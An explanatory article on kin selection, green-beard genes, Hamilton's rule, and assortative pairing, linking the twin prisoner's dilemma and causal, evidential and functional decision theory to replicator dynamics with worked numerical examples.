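# Kin selection, green-beard genes and cooperation between copies

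## Copies in a prisoner's dilemma and types in a population

Kin selection is a form of natural selection in which a trait spreads because it benefits its carriers' relatives, even though the carriers themselves have fewer offspring. The usual example is a worker bee that raises her mother's young and has none of her own. Family ties matter because relatives tend to inherit the same disposition to help, so help given to them often reaches other helpers. Anything else that brings helpers together can have the same effect. Biologists have described "green-beard" genes, for example, which give their bearers a visible marker and make them help whoever shows it.

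In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a similar problem from philosophy, an agent must decide whether to cooperate with a copy of herself. She cannot influence the copy's choice, but the copy will probably choose as she does. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, still disagree about whether she should cooperate. Biologists have firmly established that helping spreads when helpers meet helpers often enough. This result may seem to settle the philosophical dispute, and a small game shows how much the two problems have in common.

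### The helping game between two copies

In the helping game, two players decide separately whether to help each other. Helping costs the helper 1 and gives the partner 2. A player who withholds help defects. The payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

| | Partner helps | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 2 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if both defect.

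In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) described the same game with larger sums. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and if he leaves it, his partner receives a million. Lewis supposed that the partner is a replica of the prisoner, which could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or simply another person in the same predicament. He credited the case of near-perfect twins to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1969 had also introduced Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresaw that the player would leave a visible thousand untouched. Lewis argued that the replica's choice plays the same role as the prediction, because it is evidence about what the prisoner will do and nothing the prisoner does can change it.

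Suppose the agent gives probability p to her copy's helping. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Since her act has no effect on the copy, she keeps p the same while she compares her options:

- Helping is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.
- Defecting is worth p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p.

Defecting is better by 1, the cost of helping, for every value of p. A CDT agent therefore defects, and so does her copy, and both end with 0.

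Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that, taken as evidence, makes good outcomes most probable. An EDT agent asks how probable it is that the copy helps *given that she helps*, and how probable it is *given that she defects*. If she is certain of a match, these probabilities are 1 and 0:

- Helping is worth 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1.
- Defecting is worth 0 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 0.

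She helps, and the copy need not be perfect for this result. If it matches her with probability m whichever act she chooses, helping is worth 2m − 1 and defecting is worth 2(1 − m), so an EDT agent helps when m is above 75%. In Lewis's version, the benefit is a thousand times the cost, so the threshold is only 50.05%. Lewis concluded that the two theories can disagree even about a very poor replica.

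In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) helps her copy, as one who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) does, but she ignores merely statistical correlations, such as one between a taste for smoking and a cancer when a single lesion causes both.

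Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the two players are. He argued that each does better by defecting than he would have done by cooperating, because his choice doesn't affect his partner's. One objection is that agents who help their copies end up with 1, while agents who defect end up with 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard reply to the same objection in Newcomb's problem, that some situations reward irrational acts. A causal theorist can grant that it would be rational to cultivate a cooperative disposition beforehand and still hold that the cooperative act is irrational. Philosophers still disagree about whether defecting is rational.

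### The helping game in a population

The same game can be played without deliberation. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, set it in a very large population of asexual organisms that meet in pairs. Some are born to help whichever organism they meet, and the rest never help. Offspring inherit their parent's type without error.

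Payoffs in the game are changes from a baseline fitness, the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave. With a baseline of 2, a helper leaves 3 offspring if paired with another helper and 1 if paired with a non-helper. A non-helper leaves 4 with a helper and 2 with another non-helper. W. D. Hamilton, the biologist whose work founded the theory of kin selection, used these four numbers in 1971, in a passage that Skyrms (2002) quotes in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*.

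The replicator dynamics describe how the mix of types changes. If p is now the share of helpers, W<sub>H</sub> their average fitness and W the average fitness of the whole population, then the share of helpers in the next generation is

p′ = p × W<sub>H</sub> / W.

It follows that p′ − p = p(W<sub>H</sub> − W)/W, so a type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average and shrinks if the type does worse than average. The process need not be genetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that the same dynamics arise when people compare their own payoff with that of someone picked at random and, if that person did better, switch to their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

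In a population where 10% are helpers, everyone has a 10% chance of meeting a helper if pairs form at random. If individuals pair only with their own type, helpers always meet a helper and non-helpers never do.

| | Random pairing | Like with like |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of helpers | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 | 3 |
| Average fitness of non-helpers | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 | 2 |
| Average fitness of the population | 2.1 | 2.1 |
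| Helpers after one generation | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| Helpers after seven generations | 0.1% | 65% |

Under random pairing, the share of helpers soon falls by about half each generation and tends to zero. When like pairs with like, the ratio of helpers to non-helpers grows by half each generation, and helpers pass 99% in the seventeenth. The population's average fitness starts out the same in both cases, because one individual in ten gives up 1 unit of fitness to provide 2, and pairing changes only who receives the benefit. Most real populations lie between these extremes, and biologists use a quantity called relatedness to describe where.

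Another common tool is the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that a few mutants cannot displace once everyone follows it. In John Maynard Smith's definition, a strategy is stable if, for every mutant, it does better against itself than the mutant does against it. If the two do equally well against the strategy, it must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. Defecting is stable in the helping game, since against a defector, another defector gets 0 and a helper gets −1. Helping is not, since against a helper, another helper gets 1 and a defector gets 2.

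This definition assumes random pairing, so a rare mutant meets almost nobody except the established type. Under that assumption, helpers cannot invade a population of defectors. This protection no longer holds if the rare helpers meet only each other, because they then avoid the defecting majority. The result that defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore correct, but it has little bearing on populations in which pairing is far from random.

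### How far the analogy goes

Each fitness in the population equals the corresponding agent's expected value plus a baseline of 2. With p at 0.1, a CDT agent values helping at −0.8 and defecting at 0.2, and the fitnesses under random pairing are 1.2 and 2.2. An EDT agent who is certain of a match values the two acts at 1 and 0, and the fitnesses when like pairs with like are 3 and 2. Skyrms turned this agreement into a general formula for fitness. The underlying correspondence is as follows.

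| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Population |
|---|---|
| The agent | A type, such as "helper" |
| The copy | A partner of the same type |
| The choice between helping and defecting | The competition between helpers and non-helpers |
| The probability that the copy helps, given that the agent helps | The proportion of helpers whose partner is a helper |
| The expected value of an act | The average fitness of a type |

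The agent corresponds to the type, not to any single organism. An individual helper has no options to compare, because its behaviour is fixed at birth. Skyrms remarks that the real players in evolutionary game theory are the strategies, since they outlast individuals.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. The proportions in the right-hand column are facts about the population, which a biologist could in principle establish by counting pairs, whereas the probabilities in the left-hand column are an agent's beliefs and may be mistaken. If she thinks a stranger is far more like her than he is, then under EDT she should help someone who is likely to defect. This kind of error can't affect a type's growth in a population, which depends on the partners the type actually has.

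More importantly, nothing in a population shows what would have happened if an individual had acted differently. When like always pairs with like, each helper leaves 3 offspring. If one helper had withheld its help, its partner would still have helped, and the first helper would have left 4. Lewis could therefore accept every figure for this population, agree that helpers prosper in it, and still argue that each of them would have done better by defecting. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether the comparison between types or the comparison between a helper's possible acts matters for rational choice. We cannot use the replicator dynamics to decide between them, because the dynamics depend only on the average success of each type.

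The source of the correlation also differs. Twins in the philosophical case choose alike because they reason alike. Helpers in a population may meet because they were born in the same nest or prefer the same habitat, and the dynamics are the same whatever the reason. The reason matters to an FDT agent, who gives weight only to correlations that come from a shared decision procedure. It is not obvious that two organisms with the same gene for helping share a procedure in the relevant sense.

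### Acts, preferences and decision rules

Even where selection clearly favours helping, it could be favouring an act, a preference or a decision rule. In a population of hard-wired types, it favours an act, such as helping whoever is nearby. In creatures that make choices, it might instead favour a preference, meaning how much an agent cares about each outcome, including what happens to others. Or it might favour a decision rule, which determines how an agent acts given her beliefs and preferences. CDT, EDT and FDT are decision rules, and none of them requires an agent to be selfish or generous.

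Different combinations of decision theory and values can produce the same act. Suppose helping lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2. A CDT agent who cares about her partner's payoff as much as her own will help, because she counts this as a net gain of 1 whatever her partner does. An EDT agent who cares only about her own payoff will also help, provided that her partner is a close enough copy. An observer who saw them play only against copies could not tell them apart. Against a stranger whose choice has no connection with theirs, the selfish EDT agent would defect, while the CDT agent would still help if her concern extended to strangers.

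Okasha and Martens distinguish the act from the preference for this reason. In their model, rational players who care only about their own payoffs always defect, but altruism can spread if pairing is sufficiently assortative, meaning that players tend to meet their own type. A biologist who wants to describe evolved organisms as if they were rational players must therefore credit them with some other goal. Okasha and Martens also show that more than one goal would lead to the same behaviour, so the spread of helping is not enough to determine which goal to credit them with.

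According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, human twins in experiments cooperate with each other more often than strangers do, but nothing suggests that they do so because of the argument about replicas. They may simply be fond of each other. Researchers can study language models more directly, by changing how a model plays and then asking which theory it endorses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes a model that played the helping game against copies of itself during reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training by reward. Afterwards, the model favoured causal decision theory more often, even in abstract discussion.

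## Hamilton's rule and what relatedness measures

Pairing can range from random to perfectly sorted, and Hamilton's rule gives the point in that range where helping begins to spread. Helping spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the partner, b is the benefit to the partner, and c is the cost to the helper. The rule follows from the replicator dynamics in a few lines, and the derivation shows what kind of quantity relatedness is.

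### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a helper's partner is a helper with probability h, and that a non-helper's partner is a helper with probability n. Relatedness is the difference between these two probabilities:

r = h − n.

With the same baseline fitness of 2 as before, the average fitnesses of the two types are:

- Helpers: W<sub>H</sub> = 2 + hb − c
- Non-helpers: W<sub>N</sub> = 2 + nb

Subtracting one from the other gives W<sub>H</sub> − W<sub>N</sub> = (h − n)b − c = rb − c.

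Since the population's average fitness W is pW<sub>H</sub> + (1 − p)W<sub>N</sub>, helpers exceed it by (1 − p)(W<sub>H</sub> − W<sub>N</sub>), and the replicator equation becomes

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(rb − c) / W.

As long as both types exist, p, 1 − p and W are all positive, so the share of helpers rises when rb > c and falls when rb < c. In the helping game, with b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is r = 1/2.

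The probabilities h and n constrain each other, because every mixed pair contains one helper and one non-helper. There must be as many helpers with a non-helping partner as non-helpers with a helping one, so p(1 − h) = (1 − p)n. Together with r = h − n, this gives h = r + (1 − r)p and n = (1 − r)p. It is as if each individual met its own type for certain with probability r, and otherwise met a random member of the population. With 10% helpers, the results are:

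| | Strangers, r = 0 | Half-siblings, r = 1/4 | Full siblings, r = 1/2 | Clones, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers whose partner helps | 10% | 32.5% | 55% | 100% |
| Non-helpers whose partner helps | 10% | 7.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Average fitness of helpers | 1.2 | 1.65 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Average fitness of non-helpers | 2.2 | 2.15 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Helpers after one generation | 5.7% | 7.9% | 10% | 14.3% |

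Full siblings are exactly at the threshold, where rb = c, as in Hamilton's 1971 example. Changing the share of helpers, p, would change the fitnesses but not which type has the higher fitness, because rb − c does not depend on p.

The evidential agent's 75% threshold in the twin prisoner's dilemma is the same threshold, expressed as a match probability. If her copy matches her choice with probability m, then h = m and n = 1 − m, so r = h − n = 2m − 1, which is 1/2 when m is 75%.

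### A statistic that pedigrees estimate

The derivation uses only the two probabilities, not family ties. If we score helpers 1 and non-helpers 0, and plot each partner's score against the individual's own, the least-squares line has a height of n at 0 and h at 1, so its slope is h − n, which is r. This slope is a regression coefficient, equal to the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the individual's own score. Van Veelen (2025) measures relatedness this way in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*.

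Hamilton's 1964 papers described relatedness only roughly, in terms of genetic correlation, according to Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*. In 1970, Hamilton used an equation for evolutionary change that George Price had just published and found that the right measure was the regression of the recipient's genotype on the actor's. As Frank explains it, r converts the actor's deviation from the population average into the recipient's. For example, if helpers score 1, others score 0, and 10% of the population are helpers, the average is 0.1 and a helper is 0.9 above it. The helper's full sibling has an expected score of 0.55, which is 0.45 above the average, or half the helper's deviation.

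Biologists seldom know who carries a gene for helping, but they often know who is related to whom, so they can estimate r from the pedigree. If an organism has one copy of each gene and gets it from either parent with equal chance, a helper's full sibling got its copy from the same parent half the time, and is then a helper too. Otherwise, the sibling's copy came from the other parent, who is a helper with probability p if parents mate at random. So h is 1/2 + p/2. By the same reasoning, n is p/2, and the difference, r, is 1/2. Half-siblings share only one parent, and each got its copy from that parent with probability 1/2, so both did with probability 1/4, which is their r. Hamilton's 1964 list gives 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

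These figures are estimates because they depend on assumptions about everyone outside the pedigree. If helpers mated only with helpers, and non-helpers only with non-helpers, full siblings would always be the same type and r would be 1, but a pedigree that treated the parents as unrelated would still give 1/2. The pedigree can also miss similarity that doesn't come from recent ancestry, such as a shared preference for a habitat. Hamilton wrote in 1975, in a passage that Frank quotes, that kinship is "just one way of getting positive regression". Where the two measures differ, the statistical one determines whether helping spreads.

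### Why sharing most genes is not enough

Relatedness, r, is how much more likely a helper's partner is to carry the gene for helping than a non-helper's partner is. Members of a species have most of their genes in common, but that alone does not make selection favour helping. Suppose that 99% of a population are helpers and that pairs form at random. A helper's partner carries the gene for helping 99% of the time, but so does a non-helper's partner, and r is therefore 0. Helpers average 2.98 offspring and non-helpers 3.98, so helping declines even though almost everyone who benefits from it carries the gene.

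Now suppose that members of the same population pair with full siblings. A helper's sibling helps 99.5% of the time, hardly more often than a stranger would, but a non-helper's sibling helps only 49.5% of the time. The difference between these rates is r, which is still 1/2. When the gene is common, kinship matters mostly because it leaves non-helpers with less help. Genes that every member of the species carries don't affect the calculation, because a gene with no rival version cannot become more or less common.

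### Two ways of counting offspring

Biologists use two measures of fitness to work out whether selection favours helping. Neighbour-modulated fitness counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it owes to help from others. The derivation of Hamilton's rule used this measure. Inclusive fitness assigns effects to the individual that causes them, so it leaves out the help an individual receives and adds the effects of its behaviour on others, weighted by relatedness.

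Consider 1,000 individuals, of whom 100 are helpers, all paired with full siblings. By neighbour-modulated fitness, the count is as follows:

- Of the 100 helpers, 55 have a helping partner and leave 3 offspring each, while 45 do not and leave 1 each. That makes 210, or 2.1 per helper.
- Of the 900 non-helpers, 45 have a helping partner and leave 4 offspring each, while 855 do not and leave 2 each. That makes 1,890, or 2.1 per non-helper.

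Inclusive fitness leaves out the offspring an individual has because of help it receives. On this count, a helper has 2 − 1 = 1 offspring of its own. It also gives its sibling 2 more, which count for half, so its total is 2. A non-helper has 2 of its own and adds none to its sibling's, so its total is also 2. These totals are lower than the 2.1 from the other method, which includes help received, but both methods give helpers and non-helpers equal totals.

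Counting both the help received and the help given would be a mistake. Helpers receive 1 more than non-helpers on average, since (0.55 − 0.05) × 2 = 1. The help they give is also worth 1 after weighting. Adding both and subtracting the cost of 1 gives helpers an apparent advantage of 1, even though their share of the population does not change. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, show that for full siblings this double counting replaces the correct condition, b/2 > c, with b > c. If help were worth only 1.5, helping would die out among full siblings, but double counting would wrongly predict that it spreads.

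In 2019, the biologists Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions proposed a measure that keeps all of an individual's own offspring and adds the weighted effects of its help. They thought the standard method removes too much. They imagined a species in which one member of each pair breeds and can do so only if the other helps. If the breeder gets no credit for offspring that depend on help, it seems better to be the helper, which is absurd. Wild and West replied that inclusive fitness removes only the effects of differences between an individual's social surroundings and the population average. A breeder who expects the usual help and switches to helping loses 2 offspring and gains 2r, a net loss unless the two are clones.

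Fromhage and Jennions knew about the double counting. They correct for it by comparing an individual's score with the score it would have had if it alone had acted differently. The help it receives is the same in both scores and cancels out. In the cases that Wild and West examine, only the ordinary effect on inclusive fitness remains, so the new measure makes no new predictions there. Wild and West add that nobody has shown that the correction always has this result.

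Birch and Okasha (2015) point out in *Kin Selection and Its Critics* that the two standard measures, neighbour-modulated fitness and inclusive fitness, usually give the same prediction about which behaviour will evolve, so the choice between them is largely a matter of convenience. Theorists increasingly prefer neighbour-modulated fitness because it is easier to apply. Inclusive fitness has the advantage of counting only what an individual controls, so a biologist can ask what an animal should do to increase it. The contrast resembles the one between evidential and causal decision theory.

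Biologists can also treat each pair as a small group, an approach called multilevel selection. In a mixed pair, the helper leaves 1 offspring and the non-helper 4, so selection within pairs works against helping. But two helpers leave 6 offspring between them, a mixed pair 5 and two non-helpers 4, so selection between pairs favours helping. Among full siblings, these two effects cancel exactly. Birch and Okasha note that most researchers in the field consider this approach equivalent to kin selection, at least where individuals live in separate groups.

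### A bonus when two helpers meet

In the helping game, help is worth 2 whoever receives it, and it costs 1 whether or not the partner helps in return. Real cooperation is often different. Two animals that hunt together may catch prey that neither could catch alone. Suppose, then, that each of two helpers who meet receives a bonus d on top of the usual payoffs. Helpers now average 2 + h(b + d) − c, while non-helpers still average 2 + nb. Helping spreads when

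rb + hd > c, or equivalently rb + [r + (1 − r)p]d > c.

The condition now depends on p, the share of helpers. If d is 0.8, two helpers get 1.8 each, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because a lone defector gets 2. For half-siblings the condition becomes 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75p) > 1, which holds when p is above 50%. Helpers therefore die out if they start below half the population and take over if they start above it.

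The simple rule fails here if b and c keep their original values. By that rule, helping should never spread among half-siblings, because rb is 0.5 and c is 1. Adding the bonus to b raises rb only to 2.8/4, or 0.7, which is still less than c. A negative d, which might represent help that duplicates what the partner is already doing, can have the opposite effect, so that helping spreads while it is rare but stops before everyone does it.

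The bonus is also a problem for inclusive fitness. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, explains that the method works only if each individual's reproductive success is a sum of parts, with one actor responsible for each part. Two helpers produce the bonus jointly, so neither is solely responsible for it. Wild and West, who assume that selection is weak, divide the bonus equally between the partners. Neighbour-modulated fitness doesn't require this convention, because it counts each individual's offspring.

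### The dispute over the general rule

Biologists have argued for years about how much this matters. The current dispute began with *The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010), a paper about species in which some individuals give up reproduction to raise others' young. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued that ordinary models of natural selection with an explicit population structure are simpler and better than inclusive fitness theory, and that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011) replied in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, a statement with 137 signatories, that the three had misunderstood the theory and misrepresented the evidence. Another group of defenders argued that the rule requires no restrictive assumptions.

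Birch and Okasha showed that both sides could be right, because they meant different things by "cost" and "benefit". They distinguished three versions of the rule:

| Version | What b and c stand for | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Special | The payoffs in a particular model | When payoffs simply add up |
| General | Regression coefficients for a whole population | Always |
| Approximate | The effects of a very small change in behaviour | When selection is weak and genes have additive effects |

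In the original helping game, all three versions of the rule give the same condition, r × 2 > 1, but they differ when the bonus is added. Nowak and colleagues had the special version in mind, and it does fail for half-siblings once helpers make up more than 50% of the population.

Their opponents had in mind the general version, which comes from Queller (1992), in *A general model for kin selection*. To apply it, a biologist fits a linear equation that predicts each individual's fitness from its own type and its partner's. The coefficient for the partner's type becomes b, and the coefficient for the individual's own type, with its sign reversed, becomes c. The equation has no term for the bonus, so the fitting procedure distributes the bonus between b and c. For half-siblings with d = 0.8, the coefficients are:

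| Share of helpers | Fitted b | Fitted c | rb | Helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.21 | 0.79 | 0.55 | Decline |
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Hold steady |
| 90% | 2.59 | 0.41 | 0.65 | Increase |

The general version is right in every row. But the "cost" of helping falls by almost half as helpers become more common, even though the act itself hasn't changed. In 2011, Nowak and colleagues objected that such coefficients depend on the whole population and have "no explanatory power for theory or experiment". Birch and Okasha accept part of this criticism. A biologist can't assume that a trait that satisfies the general rule now will still do so once it is more common. In some models, an increase in relatedness also raises the ratio of cost to benefit, and so makes cooperation less likely to evolve.

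Most kin selection theorists work with the approximate version. Suppose that individuals help with probability z, and that a mutant helps slightly more often. Each unit of extra help costs the mutant 1 − 0.8z, because the help sometimes earns the bonus, and benefits the partner by 2 + 0.8z. Among half-siblings, selection favours the increase if (2 + 0.8z)/4 > 1 − 0.8z, which is true when z is above 1/2. This version accounts for the bonus and can predict which way behaviour will evolve, but only when it changes in small steps.

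Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) criticised the general version of Hamilton's rule in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, showing that its coefficients need not measure the effects of behaviour. Birch recounts their example of a "hanger-on", an animal with a trait that makes it seek out fit partners. Fit individuals then tend to have hangers-on as partners, so the regression gives the trait a positive "benefit", although it helps nobody. The general rule still correctly predicts that selection does not favour the trait, because rb equals c, but b cannot be interpreted as a causal effect of the trait.

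Birch agrees with critics that the general rule is close to a tautology. It resembles the statement that a candidate wins an American presidential election if and only if she gets more than 269 electoral votes, which does not help anyone predict or explain her victory. He defends the rule as a way of classifying explanations. If an act lowers its performer's lifetime reproduction but still spreads by natural selection, rb must be positive, and the biologist has to look for the source of the relatedness. Levin and Grafen (2019) take a similar view in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*. They accept the technical objections but argue that studying social behaviour would be nearly impossible without inclusive fitness.

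Van Veelen, a long-standing critic, has offered a different solution. Defenders of the general version often point out that it always gives the right direction of selection, but he notes that much cruder rules do too. One could ignore partners, fit a line that predicts fitness from the individual's own type, and conclude that helping spreads when the slope is positive. In the original helping game, that slope is rb − c, so the conclusion would always be correct. But a positive slope would make a costly act look as if it benefited the helper. Van Veelen thinks biologists make the same kind of mistake when they leave the bonus out of the equation and so count its effect in b and c.

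His remedy is to fit an equation that matches how fitness actually depends on behaviour, and to derive a version of Hamilton's rule from it. If payoffs are additive, the result is rb > c. With a bonus, it is rb + [r + (1 − r)p]d > c, which Queller proposed in 1985. The payoffs b, c and d then remain constant, and only their weights depend on the population. More complicated interactions require further terms. Biologists should therefore ask which version fits a given behaviour, since no test can refute the general version with fitted coefficients.

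One of the paper's referees still objected that the standard rule is already exact, so there is nothing to generalise. This does not answer van Veelen, who accepts that the rule is exact and disputes only what its coefficients mean. Another referee observed that defenders think the coefficients merely describe a population, and that problems arise only when they go on to make causal or predictive claims. The new version also has limits. Allen (2025) explains in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that a biologist who fits either equation to data must already know how many offspring each individual left, and therefore whether the trait increased, though the richer equation can describe more accurately why it did.

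## Correlated encounters without kinship

Helpers can meet other helpers more often than expected by chance, even when none of them are related. In a 1975 paper, Hamilton called kinship one way among others of getting a positive regression, and added that the source of the correlation makes no difference. Altruists might settle near other altruists because they are relatives, because they recognise one another, or because the gene for helping also makes its carriers prefer the same habitat.

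Skyrms (2007) argued in *Evolution and the social contract* that any explanation of cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma needs a correlation of this sort. Defectors always do better under random pairing, so an explanation must involve either a different game or non-random pairing. The explanations differ in where the correlation comes from and whether it is strong enough to favor cooperation while cooperators are still few.

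### A fixed chance of meeting one's own type

In 1979 the biologist Alan Grafen proposed the simplest model of such a correlation. An individual meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, as in the derivation of Hamilton's rule. Grafen was writing about games between relatives, but the model does not specify what causes the correlation. According to *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games* (Bergstrom, 2000), Grafen showed that adding r times a relative's payoff to an individual's own does not always predict the evolutionary outcome, because the sum ignores the individual's extra chance of playing against its own strategy.

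The geneticists Ilan Eshel and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza used the model in 1982 to ask how much assortment cooperation needs. They found two thresholds. Above the higher one, cooperation is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Below the lower one, defection is the only stable strategy in a prisoner's dilemma. In the helping game both thresholds are 1/2. If two helpers who meet each get the bonus of 0.8 described earlier, the thresholds separate:

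- Helpers can invade a population of defectors if r × 2.8 > 1, so r must exceed about 0.36.
- Helpers can resist defectors once everyone helps if 2r + 0.8 > 1, so r need only exceed 0.1.

Half-siblings, with r = 0.25, fall between the two. That is why helping could take over among them only from a majority.

The economist Theodore Bergstrom defined a general measure of this correlation, the index of assortativity, in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2001; journal publication 2003). The index is equivalent to r, except that it can vary with the share of cooperators, whereas r in Grafen's model is constant. Bergstrom calculated it for relatives, for traits that children learn from their parents, and for players who choose their partners.

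These results assume an infinite population, in which random fluctuations average out. Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, applied Grafen's pairing to a finite population, where one individual at a time reproduces and another dies at random. They compared the chance that a single cooperator's descendants take over a population of defectors with the chance that a single defector's descendants take over a population of cooperators. With the payoffs of the helping game, their formula gives the cooperator the higher chance exactly when r is above 1/2.

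### When cooperators have to find each other

A fixed r is a reasonable assumption for siblings, because a helper's sibling is likely to have inherited the same gene however rare it is elsewhere. It is less reasonable for strangers who must search for one another. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Skyrms described a population in which cooperators first try to pair with each other, and whoever is left over then pairs at random.

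Suppose that a share p of the population cooperates, and that each cooperator meets one random individual in the first stage. With probability p that individual is another cooperator, and the two pair off. The leftovers are the unlucky cooperators, who make up p(1 − p) of the original population, and all the defectors, who make up 1 − p. Cooperators are therefore p/(1 + p) of the leftovers, and it follows that:

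- a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability h = p + (1 − p) × p/(1 + p) = 2p/(1 + p);
- a defector's partner cooperates with probability n = p/(1 + p);
- r = h − n = p/(1 + p).

r rises from 0 when cooperators are very rare to 1/2 when almost everyone cooperates. In Skyrms's game, two cooperators get 0.9 each and two defectors get 0.6 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

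| Share of cooperators | r | Average payoff of cooperators | Average payoff of defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Cooperators do better than defectors only when they make up more than 75% of the population. A population that starts above that threshold ends up all cooperating, one that starts below it ends up all defecting, and both outcomes are stable. The helping game has a stricter requirement, an r of more than 1/2. This way of searching never provides that, so helping always declines. If help were worth 3 instead of 2, the requirement would fall to 1/3 and the threshold would be 50%.

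A rare cooperative type may thus be unable to start spreading, even if it could persist once common, because a cooperator among defectors may find nobody to pair with, however hard it searches. Grafen's model leaves out this difficulty. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert point out in *Positive and negative selective assortment* that an individual in that model meets its own type with probability r even if the population contains no other member of the type. This makes sense for a mutant whose siblings carry the same mutation, but not for a lone cooperator among strangers.

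The same gap appears in theories that don't involve searching. Skyrms considered pairs who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a 60% chance of another round each time. Some players always defect. Others play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move. Over the whole series, tit for tat earns 7.5 against itself and 4 against a constant defector, who earns 7 against tit for tat and 5 against another defector. Tit for tat therefore does better only if more than two-thirds of the population already plays it. Skyrms concluded that such models explain how cooperation lasts but not how it starts. In 1981, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that it began in families, where r does not depend on how common cooperators are, and spread outwards from there.

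### A row of neighbours

Cooperators can also begin to spread if they happen to live side by side. In another of Skyrms's examples, individuals stand in a row and interact with their neighbours. A block of four cooperators grows, but one or two on their own die out. Defectors survive at the edges.

One simple rule that gives this pattern works as follows. Each individual plays with the neighbour on either side and takes the average of its payoffs. It then looks at itself and at the two nearest individuals in each direction, and adopts the strategy of whoever did best. With the payoffs of 0.9, 0, 1 and 0.6, a block of four in a long row of defectors produces these averages:

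| Individual | Its neighbours | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the block | Two cooperators | 0.90 |
| Cooperator at the end of the block | One of each | 0.45 |
| Defector beside the block | One of each | 0.80 |
| Defector further away | Two defectors | 0.60 |

The defector next to the block sees that a cooperator two places away, inside the block, did better, so it switches to cooperating. The cooperator at the end of the block sees the same success and keeps cooperating. The next defector out sees nobody more successful than the defector beside it, so it keeps defecting. The block therefore grows from four cooperators to six, then to eight. In an isolated pair, neither cooperator has cooperators on both sides. Each averages 0.45 while the defectors next to them average 0.8, so both switch to defecting. A single cooperator gets a payoff of zero and also switches.

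When the cooperators get near the end of the row, the last defector has only one neighbour. Once that neighbour cooperates, the defector averages 1, more than anybody else, and the two nearest cooperators copy it. The resulting group of three defectors then shrinks to two and then one, and the cycle repeats, so cooperation spreads through nearly the whole row but never all of it.

The correlation comes from position alone, since nobody in the row recognises anybody or chooses a partner. Counting two neighbours for each member, six of the eight neighbours in the block of four are cooperators, against two of the four in a pair. The outcome also depends on how far individuals can see. If they could copy only an immediate neighbour, the defector beside the block would never see the successful cooperators inside it, and the block would stay at four. Skyrms credits this point to Eshel and two co-authors,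 who found in 1999 that cooperation spreads reliably when individuals imitate over a sufficiently wider neighbourhood than the one they interact in. The size of the benefit matters too. With the payoffs of the helping game, the inside cooperator and the defector beside the block would tie at 1, and any smaller benefit would stop the block from growing. Where neighbours also compete for space or food, the advantage of living together may shrink or vanish.

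### Which correlations a population allows

If everyone has exactly one partner, the meeting probabilities h and n must satisfy the earlier equation p(1 − h) = (1 − p)n, so not every combination is possible. In *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, Sobkowicz (2003) describes the two sides as different ways of counting the same matches.

This limits how a probability from the twin prisoner's dilemma can be applied to a population. For example, the evidential agent's threshold of 75% corresponds to h = 0.75 and n = 0.25, and with those values the equation holds only if exactly half the population helps. If 10% help and r is still 1/2, helpers match their partners 55% of the time and non-helpers 95% of the time. The two matching rates can therefore differ greatly while r, the quantity that matters for selection, stays the same.

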